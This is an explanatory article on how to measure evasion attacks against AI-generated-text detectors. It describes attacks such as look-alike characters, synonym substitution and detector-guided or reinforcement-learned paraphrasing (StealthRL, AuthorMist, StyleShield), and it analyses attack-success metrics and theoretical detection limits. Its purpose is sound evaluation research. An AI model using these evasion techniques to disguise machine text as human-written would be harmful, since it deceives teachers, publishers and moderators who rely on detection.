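# Testing Evasion Attacks on Weak and Strong Detectors: How Detector Strength Changes the Conclusion

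## Detectors, thresholds and evasion attacks

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Teachers, publishers and content moderators use these detectors. An evasion attack alters machine-generated text so that an already trained detector classifies it as human-written, and some tools are built to do this.

Researchers usually measure an attack by the share of altered texts that the detector passes, which overstates the attack's effect if the detector already missed many of the originals. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) tested several attacks, including AuthorMist, a language model trained to paraphrase text past detectors. Against a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, AuthorMist succeeded 94% of the time, but the detector had missed 80% of the same texts unaltered, so the attack raised the miss rate by 14 percentage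 points.

Detectors for deepfake images and for malware also turn a score into a verdict, and most of the vocabulary below carries over to them.

### From a score to a verdict

A detector gives a text a single numerical score, and a higher score means that the text looks more machine-made. Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn that score into a verdict. In *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues), the detector f flags a text Y when f(Y) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that a machine wrote the text. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *MELD* about their own detector, whose scores run from 0 to 1.

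The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that the detector flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that it flags. Both rates change with the threshold, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold. The invented scores below show the trade-off between the two rates for ten human texts, five machine texts, and paraphrases of those five machine texts.

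| Texts | Scores | Flagged at 0.30 | Flagged at 0.50 | Flagged at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.82 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Machine, untouched | 0.35, 0.55, 0.70, 0.88, 0.95 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Machine, paraphrased | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.90 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector has an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80% on unmodified text. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers the FPR to 0% and the TPR to 40%.

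A third measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The original machine texts and the human texts form 50 pairs, and the machine text scores higher in 45 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. After the paraphrase, it scores higher in 46 pairs and the AUROC rises to 0.92. But at the threshold of 0.85, the detector catches one machine text instead of two, because the paraphrase lowered the machine texts' high scores and raised their low ones.

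Paraphrasing can raise a real detector's AUROC while lowering its TPR at a low FPR. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) paraphrased machine texts and scored them with nine detectors. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.74 to 0.68. Even on unattacked text, a higher AUROC does not always mean better detection at a low FPR. RADAR had the highest AUROC on unattacked text, 0.874, but at 1% FPR it detected only 24% of the machine texts, compared with 74% for Binoculars.

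To measure TPR at 1% FPR, a tester sets the threshold from human texts alone, at the score that only 1% of them exceed. Ranganath and Ramesh used 15,310 human texts for this. Shill and Nandi set the threshold on half of their human texts and checked it on the remaining half, where it flagged 1.1% in one corpus and 0.9% in the other. The tester should then keep the same threshold for the attacked texts. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors, enforces this rule, since refitting the threshold to each attack would hide any rise in false alarms.

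A threshold that gives a certain FPR on one set of texts can give a different FPR on another, though. When Li and colleagues applied their stored threshold for a nominal 1% FPR to their validation texts, it flagged 1.6% of the human texts, and 5.5% of those with at most 192 words. Some detectors cannot reach a low FPR at all. In *RAID* (2024), by Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, a benchmark of more than six million machine texts, the FPR of the commercial detector ZeroGPT never fell below 16.9%.

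### Why the false positive rate has to be low

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by a machine. A detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of 9.24% will flag about 88 of the 950 human-written essays, so even if it catches every machine-written essay, most of the students it flags are innocent. An FPR of 1% reduces the false flags to nine or ten, and an FPR of 0.1% reduces them to about one. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, measured the 9.24% rate for Originality.ai, a competitor of their own company, and made the same point about flagged texts being mostly human.

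False positives are also more common for some groups of writers than for others. Shill and Nandi cite 2023 work by Liang and colleagues in which detectors flagged more than 60% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the 91 essays in that set, which they had kept out of its training data. Newer detectors may well have fixed this failure, but this evidence comes from the company that sells Pangram.

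What counts as a false positive depends on what counts as AI text. Many commercial detectors have a middle label for writing that mixes human and machine work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before the release of ChatGPT and found that both rarely labeled these essays simply "AI". Counting "mixed" as AI and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate tenfold. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) likewise finds a high false positive rate, even for Pangram, when AI text is defined by something other than its origin.

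### What the detectors read

Developers build trained classifiers by training a neural network on texts labeled "human" or "machine", and the network learns whatever word choices and habits of style separate the two groups. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, the one in the opening case, is built on the language model of the same name and was trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the detector's accuracy on GPT-2 text at 95% and that later evaluations found much lower accuracy. The MAGE detector was trained on a much more varied collection of texts, also called MAGE. RADAR's developers trained it in rounds against a paraphrasing model to prepare it for rewritten text.

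Likelihood-based detectors need no labelled examples. They use an ordinary language model to calculate how probable each word in a text is, since machine text tends to consist of words to which a language model assigns high probability. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual words with that of alternatives the model could have generated in the same places. Binoculars compares the probabilities calculated by two related language models. Results depend heavily on the underlying model. In Shill and Nandi's test, Fast-DetectGPT caught 69% of unaltered machine texts at 1% FPR with GPT-Neo, but 38% with the smallest GPT-2. If a paper names only Fast-DetectGPT and not the underlying model, readers can't tell how strong the detector was.

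Commercial detectors are mostly trained classifiers too, but outsiders can reach them only through a website or a paid interface. Pangram is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. To reduce false positives, its makers search a pool of about 28 million human documents for ones that an early version wrongly flags, have language models write matching texts, and train on both. GPTZero's makers describe a model that classifies a text sentence by sentence, along with defences against paraphrasing and look-alike characters. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first among seven detectors and GPTZero second. Originality.ai stood out in that comparison for catching more machine text but also flagging more human text.

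*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detector companies advertise accuracies above 99%, mostly based on their own benchmarks. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best closed general-purpose language models now match trained detectors when asked to judge authorship.

Watermark detectors count how often a text uses words from a hidden set that the language model is programmed to favour.

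Detectors can change between versions while keeping the same name. Dugan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPTZero caught 66.5% of machine texts at 5% FPR. Li and colleagues report that on the same benchmark's public leaderboard in September 2026, GPTZero caught 95.7% of unattacked text at a stricter 1% FPR. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the public benchmark, a risk Dugan and colleagues foresaw, but a 2024 result for GPTZero clearly describes a different product.

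### Kinds of attack

Character edits change how the computer stores the words, for instance by using look-alike letters from another alphabet or adding invisible characters. The text looks normal to a human reader, but the detector receives broken-up input. Software that cleans the text before it reaches the detector can undo much of this.

Word substitution replaces some words with synonyms. In Shill and Nandi's test, it replaced about a fifth of the words in a typical document. It hurts likelihood-based detectors most because it removes the predictable words their scores depend on. It had little effect on trained classifiers.

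In a paraphrase attack, a second language model rewrites the whole text. Plain paraphrasing was the standard way to evade detectors in 2023 but has since become much less effective. The rewriting model leaves its own patterns in the text, which may be as easy to detect as those of the first model.

Detector-guided rewriting adds feedback from a detector. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase a text piece by piece, and at each step they kept the continuation that a detector scored as most human. Ranganath and Ramesh used the feedback in training instead. They rewarded their paraphrasing model, StealthRL, for low scores from two detectors and, less strongly, for keeping the meaning. The detector that supplies the scores is called the guidance detector. The text may later face a different detector, and success against that one is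 called transfer.

Style imitation takes place before there is a text to rewrite. Shi and colleagues searched for an added instruction that makes a chatbot imitate the style of a chosen passage, and picked the one whose outputs a detector caught least often.

### What the attacker has

Dugan and colleagues assume, for all eleven attacks in their benchmark, that the attacker has only the text, knows nothing about the detector and gets a single try. Results under this assumption apply better to a careless or hurried cheat than to a determined one.

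An attacker with more access can send texts to a detector and see the scores. The attacker may query the detector while working on each text, as in Cheng and colleagues' method, or only beforehand. StealthRL takes the second approach and, once trained, rewrites each text once without querying a detector. What an attacker can see also depends on what the service reveals. Emi and Spero found that GPTZero's exported results gave a label (human, AI or mixed) without the underlying probabilities, and a label alone gives an attacker less guidance than a score.

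An attacker who has the full model can compute how each small change to the text would change the score. This is realistic for open detectors such as OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, which anyone can download. Ranganath and Ramesh nonetheless deliberately used only the scores, and Shi and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees only scores. Their results therefore do not set an upper limit on what an attacker with the full model could do.

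### Weak detectors, strong detectors and robust ones

The clean detection rate is a detector's TPR on unattacked machine text. A weak detector has a low clean detection rate on the content being tested, at a low, fixed FPR. The same detector can be strong on one kind of text and weak on another. Dugan and colleagues found that, at 5% FPR, the larger version of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector caught 96.3% of GPT-2's texts and 33.8% of GPT-4's.

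A strong general detector has a high clean detection rate at a low FPR across topics, generators and sources that it was not trained on. A good score on one benchmark is not enough to show this. The MAGE detector caught 84% of untouched machine texts in Ranganath and Ramesh's test, far more than the other three detectors, but the test texts came from the same MAGE collection that supplied its training data. Tests on kinds of text excluded from training provide better evidence. Emi and Spero removed all email from Pangram's training data and then tested it on Enron emails, where it flagged 0.8% of the human messages and missed about 2% of the machine ones. Li and colleagues tested their detector on text from DeepSeek's models, a family absent from its training, and it caught 98% at 1% FPR. In both cases the developers were testing their own product, and each test covered only one kind of unfamiliar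 text.

None of this measures how a detector performs under attack. Robustness, the ability to keep catching machine text after someone alters it, varies separately from strength on unaltered text. Dugan and colleagues measured both at 5% FPR, and the table gives the percentage of machine texts each detector caught.

| Detector | No attack | Look-alike letters | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 85.0 | 9.3 | 96.5 |
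| Binoculars | 79.6 | 37.7 | 43.5 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 66.2 | 61.0 |
| OpenAI RoBERTa (large) | 56.7 | 21.3 | 79.4 |

Originality.ai was the strongest of these detectors on clean text but by far the worst when letters were replaced with look-alikes, an attack that hardly affected GPTZero. Swapping in synonyms cut Binoculars' accuracy nearly in half but improved that of OpenAI's old detector. Dugan and colleagues guess that the old detector improved because the synonyms came from BERT, a language model of the same era, and so resembled the text it had learned to flag. Robustness therefore depends on the pairing of detector and attack.

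A detector can lose little accuracy under attack and still detect poorly. At the stricter 1% FPR, Shill and Nandi found that synonym replacement cut the share of machine text Binoculars detected from 74% to 30%, and the share RADAR detected from 24% to 16%. Binoculars lost far more, but it still detected more machine text under attack than RADAR did on unaltered text.

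## How attack success is counted, and what a weak detector does to the count

A detector that flags 1% of texts at random has a false positive rate of 1% and a clean detection rate of 1%. It misses about 99% of the texts it should flag, whether or not they have been attacked, so any attack on it has a success rate of about 99%.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked machine texts that a detector passes. At a fixed threshold it equals 1 − TPR. A teacher with only one detector may want this total, since it is the share of altered essays that will get through. But it includes texts the detector would have missed without the attack. David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, define ASR this way, report rates of 78.6% to 96.2% against individual detectors, and take them as a sign of the limits of current detection. To judge that conclusion, a reader also needs to know how many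 of the texts each detector caught before the attack.

For StealthRL, Ranganath and Ramesh also ran the same texts through the same detectors with no attack, so a reader can separate the texts the detectors missed because of the attack from those they would have missed anyway.

### StealthRL's results in full

StealthRL starts from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. Ranganath and Ramesh had it paraphrase 10,000 machine-generated texts from the training part of the MAGE collection, several times each. Its guidance detectors were OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, weighted 60% in the combined score, and Fast-DetectGPT, weighted 40%. Binoculars and the MAGE detector were held out of training for use in the test.

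The test used 14,656 machine texts from the test split of the same collection, with each detector's threshold fixed at 1% FPR. For comparison, Ranganath and Ramesh put the same texts through four other attacks: paraphrasing by Qwen3-4B with no training against detectors, Adversarial Paraphrasing, AuthorMist, and replacing letters with look-alikes. The table gives the percentage of machine texts each detector caught.

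| Attack | RoBERTa | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | MAGE | Mean caught | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 36.7 | 38.8 | 84.3 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Plain paraphrase | 11.1 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 72.0 | 28.4 | 71.6 |
| Adversarial Paraphrasing | 5.8 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 66.6 | 21.7 | 78.3 |
| AuthorMist | 5.6 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 65.1 | 20.3 | 79.7 |
| Look-alike letters | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 3.4 | 96.6 |
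| StealthRL | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 97.6 |

The headline result is StealthRL's mean ASR of 97.6%, but the mean ASR with no attack is already 55.0%, so the attack added 42.6 percentage points. This baseline makes up a larger share of the ASR for the milder attacks. AuthorMist reached 79.7% but added only 24.7 points, and a plain paraphrase added 16.6.

StealthRL's result does not depend on the three weak detectors, though. The attack also cut the share of texts that the MAGE detector caught from 84.3% to 8.9%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the attack is powerful, although the paraphrases lose some of the original meaning.

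The label "strong" needs some qualification for MAGE, because both the detector and StealthRL had trained on texts from the collection that supplied the test. Ranganath and Ramesh included this detector because it did best among those compared in the original MAGE paper, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. That ranking doesn't show how much it would catch at 1% FPR on a different collection, and Ranganath and Ramesh name their reliance on a single English benchmark as a limitation.

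### One attack measured several ways

In the table, AuthorMist best shows how the choice of measure affects the conclusion, because weak and strong detectors can both still catch some of its text. Its ASR is 94.4% on RoBERTa and 34.9% on MAGE. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the attack almost completely defeats RoBERTa and mostly fails against MAGE.

| Measure, at 1% FPR | RoBERTa | MAGE |
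|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 20.3% | 84.3% |
| Caught after AuthorMist | 5.6% | 65.1% |
| ASR | 94.4% | 34.9% |
| Absolute drop | 14.7 points | 19.2 points |
| Relative drop | 72% | 23% |
| Absolute drop from a plain paraphrase | 9.2 points | 12.3 points |
| Further drop with AuthorMist | 5.5 points | 6.9 points |

The absolute drop is the clean detection rate minus the rate under attack. AuthorMist caused a larger drop on MAGE than on RoBERTa, even though its ASR was higher against RoBERTa. Sampling error can't explain the reversal, since the 95% confidence intervals on the four detection rates extend at most 0.7 points either way.

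The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the clean detection rate. By this measure, RoBERTa is again the worse-hit detector, since it lost nearly three quarters of its 20.3% clean detection rate, while MAGE lost less than a quarter of its 84.3%.

Another weakness of the absolute drop is that it depends on the threshold. Ranganath and Ramesh also report detection rates at 5% FPR, where AuthorMist takes RoBERTa from 39.7% to 15.8%, a drop of 23.9 points, and MAGE from 93.4% to 83.9%, a drop of 9.5. RoBERTa now has the larger absolute drop as well as the larger relative one, although the attack and the texts are the same as at 1% FPR. The absolute drop is the share of texts whose scores fall below the threshold, so it depends on how many scores start just above it. At 5% FPR, most machine texts probably score so far above MAGE's threshold that a modest fall in score leaves them detected.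 The relative drops, 60% for RoBERTa and 10% for MAGE, keep the order they had at 1% FPR.

The absolute drop at a publisher's own threshold shows how many more machine texts per hundred will slip through. The relative drop shows how much of the detector's ability survives the attack. Neither is informative without the clean rate, because a 72% relative drop means about 14 more missed texts per hundred if the detector originally caught 20%, but about 65 more if it caught 90%.

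Much of AuthorMist's effect comes from paraphrasing itself. A plain paraphrase accounts for 63% of its absolute drop on RoBERTa and 64% on MAGE. The remaining 5.5 and 6.9 points might be due to AuthorMist's training against a detector, but they also include any effect of using different base models. The plain paraphrases came from Qwen3-4B, while AuthorMist was built on Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model. Using the original Qwen2.5-3B as the plain paraphraser would make the comparison cleaner.

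It is unclear which detector AuthorMist was trained against. The gap between 94.4% and 34.9% can be read as an attack that works on its own target and fails to transfer only if RoBERTa was the guidance detector and MAGE was held out. Ranganath and Ramesh do describe AuthorMist as trained on RoBERTa alone, but the settings they list for the rerun name a version of the model called "authormist-originality". FriendliAI's *AuthorMist Originality*, a hosting company's page for that model, describes it as trained to evade Originality.ai. David and Gervais trained six separate models, each against a single detector, and they mention dedicated versions for Originality.ai and for OpenAI's detector.

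If the listed settings are right, neither RoBERTa nor MAGE guided the attack, so the gap between their ASRs doesn't come from training the attack against one of them. The gap was already 64 points before the attack, when RoBERTa missed 79.7% of the texts and MAGE missed 15.7%. After AuthorMist, it was 59.5 points.

### Counting only the texts that were caught

Conditional ASR removes the texts that the detector had already missed. Write x for a machine text, x′ for the attacked version, f for the detector's score and τ for its threshold. Then:

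conditional ASR = (number of texts with f(x) ≥ τ and f(x′) < τ) ÷ (number of texts with f(x) ≥ τ)

The bottom line counts the texts that the detector caught before the attack, and the top line counts those among them that then escaped.

The relative drop can differ from the conditional ASR because an attack can also make the detector catch texts it had missed. Suppose a detector catches 40 of 100 machine texts. After an attack, 20 of those 40 escape, but the rewriting makes 10 of the other 60 look more machine-made, and the detector now catches them. It now catches 30 in total. The ASR is 70%, the relative drop is 25%, and the conditional ASR is 50%.

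A table of detection rates gives only the totals, 40 and 30, and not how many texts went from detected to undetected or the reverse. An attack can make a detector catch texts it had missed, as synonym swaps did with OpenAI's old detector in the benchmark by Dugan and colleagues. The detection rate rose there, making the relative drop negative, though some texts may still have escaped.

The totals do set limits on the conditional ASR. Let T₀ be the clean detection rate, T₁ the rate under attack, and n the share of all machine texts that the detector missed at first but caught after the attack. The share that escaped is T₀ − T₁ + n, so:

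conditional ASR = (T₀ − T₁ + n) ÷ T₀

Since n can't be negative, the relative drop is the lowest value the conditional ASR can take. The escaped texts are all among those the detector misses after the attack, which make up 1 − T₁ of the total, so the highest value is (1 − T₁) ÷ T₀, or 100% if that fraction is larger than one.

For AuthorMist, these limits put the conditional ASR between 72% and 100% on RoBERTa and between 23% and 41% on MAGE. The two ranges don't overlap, so RoBERTa lost a larger share of the texts it had caught than MAGE did, regardless of which individual texts evaded detection. StealthRL's conditional ASR on MAGE is between 89% and 100%, close to its plain ASR of 91.1%, because the two measures differ little when a detector catches most texts before the attack.

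Testers who run a detector on the original and attacked versions of each text have both scores and can count the escapes directly, while readers can only put limits on the number.

Conditional ASR also has problems as a way to compare detectors. In Ranganath and Ramesh's test, RoBERTa caught about 2,975 of the unaltered texts and MAGE caught about 12,355, so their conditional rates describe different sets of texts. The texts RoBERTa caught are probably those most like the GPT-2 output it was trained on, and they may be easier or harder to disguise than the rest. One remedy is to compare detectors only on the texts that all of them caught, but that sample is smaller and less typical.

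Chance also inflates conditional ASR. Some of the texts that a detector caught will have scored barely above the threshold, and almost any rewriting will push some of these below it. The random detector is the extreme case. If it flags a fresh 1% of texts each time, 99% of the texts it flagged in the first round will escape in the second, even if nobody has changed a word. Plain paraphrasing gives a rough idea of how much this matters with real detectors. It reduced RoBERTa's detections by a net 45% and MAGE's by a net 15%. An attack's conditional ASR should therefore be reported alongside that of an ordinary rewrite, made by the same base model without trying to evade detectors.

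### What an average over detectors hides

Papers on evasion often test several detectors and report the average in the abstract. In StealthRL, the mean AUROC across four detectors fell from 0.79 with no attack to 0.43 under attack. None of the four detectors was itself at 0.43, so the mean can wrongly suggest that all four were reduced to guessing.

| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, StealthRL |
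|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.705 | 0.055 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.661 | 0.089 |
| RoBERTa | 0.806 | 0.691 |
| MAGE | 0.983 | 0.891 |
| Mean of all four | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Mean without MAGE | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Under StealthRL, MAGE still ranked a machine text above a human text 89% of the time. Binoculars did so 5.5% of the time, so it almost always gave the human text the higher score. That result is as far from chance (50%) as 94.5% would be, although Ranganath and Ramesh describe Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as close to chance. The average of a reversed ranking and a good ranking is near 50%, which doesn't accurately describe either one.

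The mean under attack also depends heavily on which detectors are in the panel. Leaving MAGE out lowers it from 0.43 to 0.28, even though the attack is the same.

The paper's first version gave a mean TPR of 0.001 at 1% FPR, which Shill and Nandi still cite, and the current version gives 0.024. Without MAGE, the current mean would be 0.002, so adding this one stronger detector could account for nearly all of the change. However, the pool of test texts also changed between the versions, so the two means aren't directly comparable.

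Changing the test set-up can greatly alter an attack's measured success even when the detectors stay the same. To choose among their training runs, Ranganath and Ramesh used 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts and only the three weaker detectors. In this smaller test, the run with the reward weights they eventually adopted had a mean AUROC of 0.546 and a mean TPR of 0.050. On the full pool, the same three detectors average 0.278 and 0.002. Ranganath and Ramesh warn that the smaller runs were diagnostic and not comparable with the main results. The paraphrases in the small run also stayed much closer to the originals, so the two tests probably differed in more than their choice of texts.

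The mean ASR has the same weakness as the mean AUROC. Even with no attack, it is 55.0%. The three weak detectors, RoBERTa, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, contribute 51 of those points, and MAGE contributes 4. Because each detector has a quarter of the weight, the mean would still have been 51% if MAGE had caught every unaltered text.

A mean also doesn't show how often texts would evade several detectors used together. Suppose a school flags an essay when any of the four detectors does. AuthorMist's mean ASR is 79.7%, but MAGE alone caught 65.1% of its texts, so at most 34.9% could have passed all four. At most 15.7% of unaltered texts could have passed all four, compared with a mean ASR of 55.0%. The school would also get more false alarms, up to 4% of human essays if no two detectors flag the same one.

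Ranganath and Ramesh argue that combining detectors brings limited benefit, because StealthRL's effect carries over from one kind of detector to another. Their numbers fit this claim for StealthRL, where up to 91.1% of the texts could have passed all four detectors, but not for AuthorMist, Adversarial Paraphrasing or a plain paraphrase. MAGE still caught roughly two thirds or more of the texts from each of those three.

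### How a panel comes to be weak

Researchers end up testing attacks on weak detectors mostly for practical reasons, and the simplest is that the detectors are old. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector dates from the time of GPT-2, and it caught only one in five of the newer and more varied texts in the MAGE collection. It remains popular because anyone can query it without limit. Training StealthRL required scoring about 240,000 paraphrases (eight for each of 10,000 texts, over three passes), which would be slow and expensive through a commercial service.

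Ranganath and Ramesh gave RoBERTa the larger weight in StealthRL's reward because they expected a trained classifier to be harder to evade than a likelihood-based detector. But in their results, RoBERTa was the weakest of the four detectors before any attack, and MAGE, also a trained classifier, was the strongest. The type of detector was a poor guide to its strength here, and the clean detection rate would have been a better one.

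#### Smaller models inside familiar detectors

Researchers can use a smaller language model inside a likelihood-based detector to save memory and time, and still call the detector by the same name. For example, Ranganath and Ramesh ran Binoculars with two GPT-2 models of fewer than a billion parameters each, while Shill and Nandi ran it with two Falcon models of seven billion each.

The table below uses Shill and Nandi's clean detection rates for Fast-DetectGPT to show how such a change affects ASR. The first two columns of figures are theirs or follow directly from theirs. The last column gives the ASR a tester would report for a hypothetical attack that makes each version miss half the texts it used to catch and catch no new ones. It is calculated as ASR = 1 − T₀ × (1 − r), where r is the relative drop.

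| Model inside Fast-DetectGPT | Clean detection rate | ASR with no attack | ASR if the attack halves detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.38 | 62% | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.58 | 42% | 71% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.69 | 31% | 65.5% |

The imaginary attack is equally effective in all three rows, but its ASR is more than 15 points higher with the smallest model than with the largest. An attack that has no effect on the version with the smallest GPT-2 gets almost as high an ASR as one that halves the detection rate of the version with GPT-Neo.

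The smaller models are probably not the only reason Binoculars did badly in the StealthRL test. It caught 36.7% there and 74% in Shill and Nandi's test, but the two tests also used different texts. Fast-DetectGPT used GPT-Neo in both tests and still fell from 69% to 38.8%. The MAGE texts were evidently harder for likelihood-based detectors in general. Only testing both versions of Binoculars on the same texts would show how much the GPT-2 models weakened it.

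#### Relatives that count as separate detectors

A panel of detectors can be less varied than it looks. In the StealthRL table, the detection rates of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT stay within about four points of each other, both without an attack and under each of the five attacks. Both are likelihood-based and ran on older, fairly small language models. Similar rates don't prove that the two detectors flag the same texts, but the similarity suggests that half of the panel's average may come from nearly the same measurement. Binoculars is also an easier held-out test than it might seem, because it behaves so much like Fast-DetectGPT, which helped guide the attack.

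*StyleShield* (Zheng, 2026) is a plainer case. It rewrites Chinese machine text in a more human style, with a setting that controls how far the rewrite departs from the original. Zheng tested it on four detectors and concluded that one small model is enough to make "four distinct detectors" unreliable. At the strongest setting, 94.6% of the rewritten texts passed Det-v3, the detector used in training, and 100%, 99.0% and 99.1% passed the three unseen detectors.

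The 100% success rate is against Det-v2, an earlier version of Det-v3. An attack that defeats the newer version should also do well against the older one, so this result adds little evidence about detectors in general. The other two detectors are ANX-BERT, a public detector of Chinese machine text, and GPT2-Det, a multilingual detector built on GPT-2.

It is also odd that the detector that guided the attack was the hardest of the four to fool. The difference is much larger at a gentler setting, where 52.6% of texts passed Det-v3 and between 92.5% and 98.8% passed the others. Zheng reads the success on unseen detectors as consistent with StyleShield having learned a real shift from machine style to human style. That may be right, but the same numbers would appear if the unseen detectors were weaker. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how these detectors classified the unaltered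 texts.

#### Default cutoffs and missing baselines

Zheng reports no clean detection rates for the three unseen detectors, but the results for a much milder attack give an indirect idea of them. In this attack, Zheng replaced words with synonyms from a dictionary. The changes were so slight that the measured similarity to the original rounds to 1.000 and Det-v3's mean score stayed the same. Yet 84.9% of these texts passed GPT2-Det and 58.2% passed Det-v2. Either a few synonyms are enough to defeat both detectors, or both were already missing many of the originals. The second explanation seems more likely, at least for GPT2-Det, because 76.6% of the texts that an ordinary language model had rewritten also passed it.

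Det-v3, by contrast, catches every unaltered machine text in the test, because Zheng used it to select the texts. When assembling the collection that the test texts came from, Zheng kept a pair only if Det-v3 scored the machine version above 0.9 and the human version below 0.1. Det-v3's 94.6% is therefore a true conditional ASR. But the human texts in the test can't be used to estimate how often Det-v3 would flag ordinary human writing, because Zheng had already removed the ones it might have flagged.

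StyleShield's results use fixed scores of 0.5 and 0.3 as cutoffs, rather than thresholds set to a chosen false positive rate (FPR). A cutoff of 0.5 may be so high for one detector that any attack on it looks successful, and so low for another that the detector looks robust while flagging many human writers. The StealthRL results show how much the threshold can change the measured attack success rate (ASR). When Ranganath and Ramesh moved from 1% to 5% FPR, StealthRL's ASR on MAGE fell from 91.1% to 72.8%, and AuthorMist's fell from 34.9% to 16.1%.

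ANX-BERT is the most informative of StyleShield's unseen detectors. Only 12.2% of the texts with synonyms substituted passed it, and only 7.2% of those rewritten by an ordinary language model, so it was evidently catching most machine text at its cutoff of 0.5. StyleShield raised the share that passed to 99.0%. Translating the texts into English and back into Chinese, a much cruder method, raised it to 74.4%. StyleShield therefore defeated one unrelated detector that had been catching most machine text, but the results don't show how many human texts that detector also flagged at the same cutoff.

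## Why fooling one detector does not show that text is undetectable

StyleShield got 99% of its rewritten texts past ANX-BERT, so one detector, at one cutoff, misses almost all of them. Calling those texts undetectable would mean that no detector could catch them, including detectors nobody has thought of yet. A result from one detector can't support that claim on its own, however high the success rate.

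### A limit that applies to every detector

Suppose that H(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen human text is x, and M(x) is the same probability for a machine text. At a fixed threshold, a detector divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it passes. Its TPR is the sum of M(x) over the flagged texts, and its FPR is the sum of H(x) over the same texts. So:

TPR − FPR = sum of [M(x) − H(x)] over the flagged texts

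Flagging a text widens this gap if M(x) is larger than H(x), and narrows it if M(x) is smaller. The widest possible gap therefore comes from flagging exactly those texts that a machine is more likely to produce than a human. That widest gap is the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. For every detector, at every threshold:

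TPR − FPR ≤ TV

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the same inequality from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. It adds that a detector comparing M(x) with H(x) directly would reach the limit. Nobody can build that detector for real writing, because nobody knows the two probabilities. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the limit as an error rate. If human and machine texts are equally common, no detector can have an average error below ½(1 − TV).

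The inequality gives only a lower bound on TV. If a detector catches many machine texts with few false alarms, TV must be large. But a detector that catches few may simply be using a bad rule, so its failure does not show that TV is small.

In the StealthRL test, OpenAI's RoBERTa detector caught 20.3% of the unattacked machine texts at 1% FPR, so the TV between those texts and the human ones is at least about 0.19. The MAGE detector caught 84.3% of the same texts, which raises the minimum to about 0.83. RoBERTa's poor result does not weaken that bound. After the AuthorMist attack, the minimums are about 0.05 from RoBERTa and 0.64 from MAGE. A tester who had only RoBERTa might think the texts had become almost indistinguishable from human writing, when they were still easy to tell apart.

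### Does better AI make detection impossible?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this inequality into a limit on AUROC. AUROC equals the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. Since TPR can't exceed FPR + TV, and can't exceed 1, the curve always misses a triangle in the top left corner of the plot, with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle from the full area of 1 gives:

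AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)² ÷ 2 = ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate requires a much larger TV, at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that language models will imitate human writing more closely, which will shrink the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text and make reliable detection harder for any detector. The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether TV will shrink. They admit that this is very hard to check, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate TV from a sample.

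They offer two pieces of evidence. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks on an artificial language of three-word sentences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the original language. In the other, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word with its group's label, and compared the label sequences in GPT-2's output with those in human web text. The distance from human text was smaller for the largest GPT-2 model than for the smallest.

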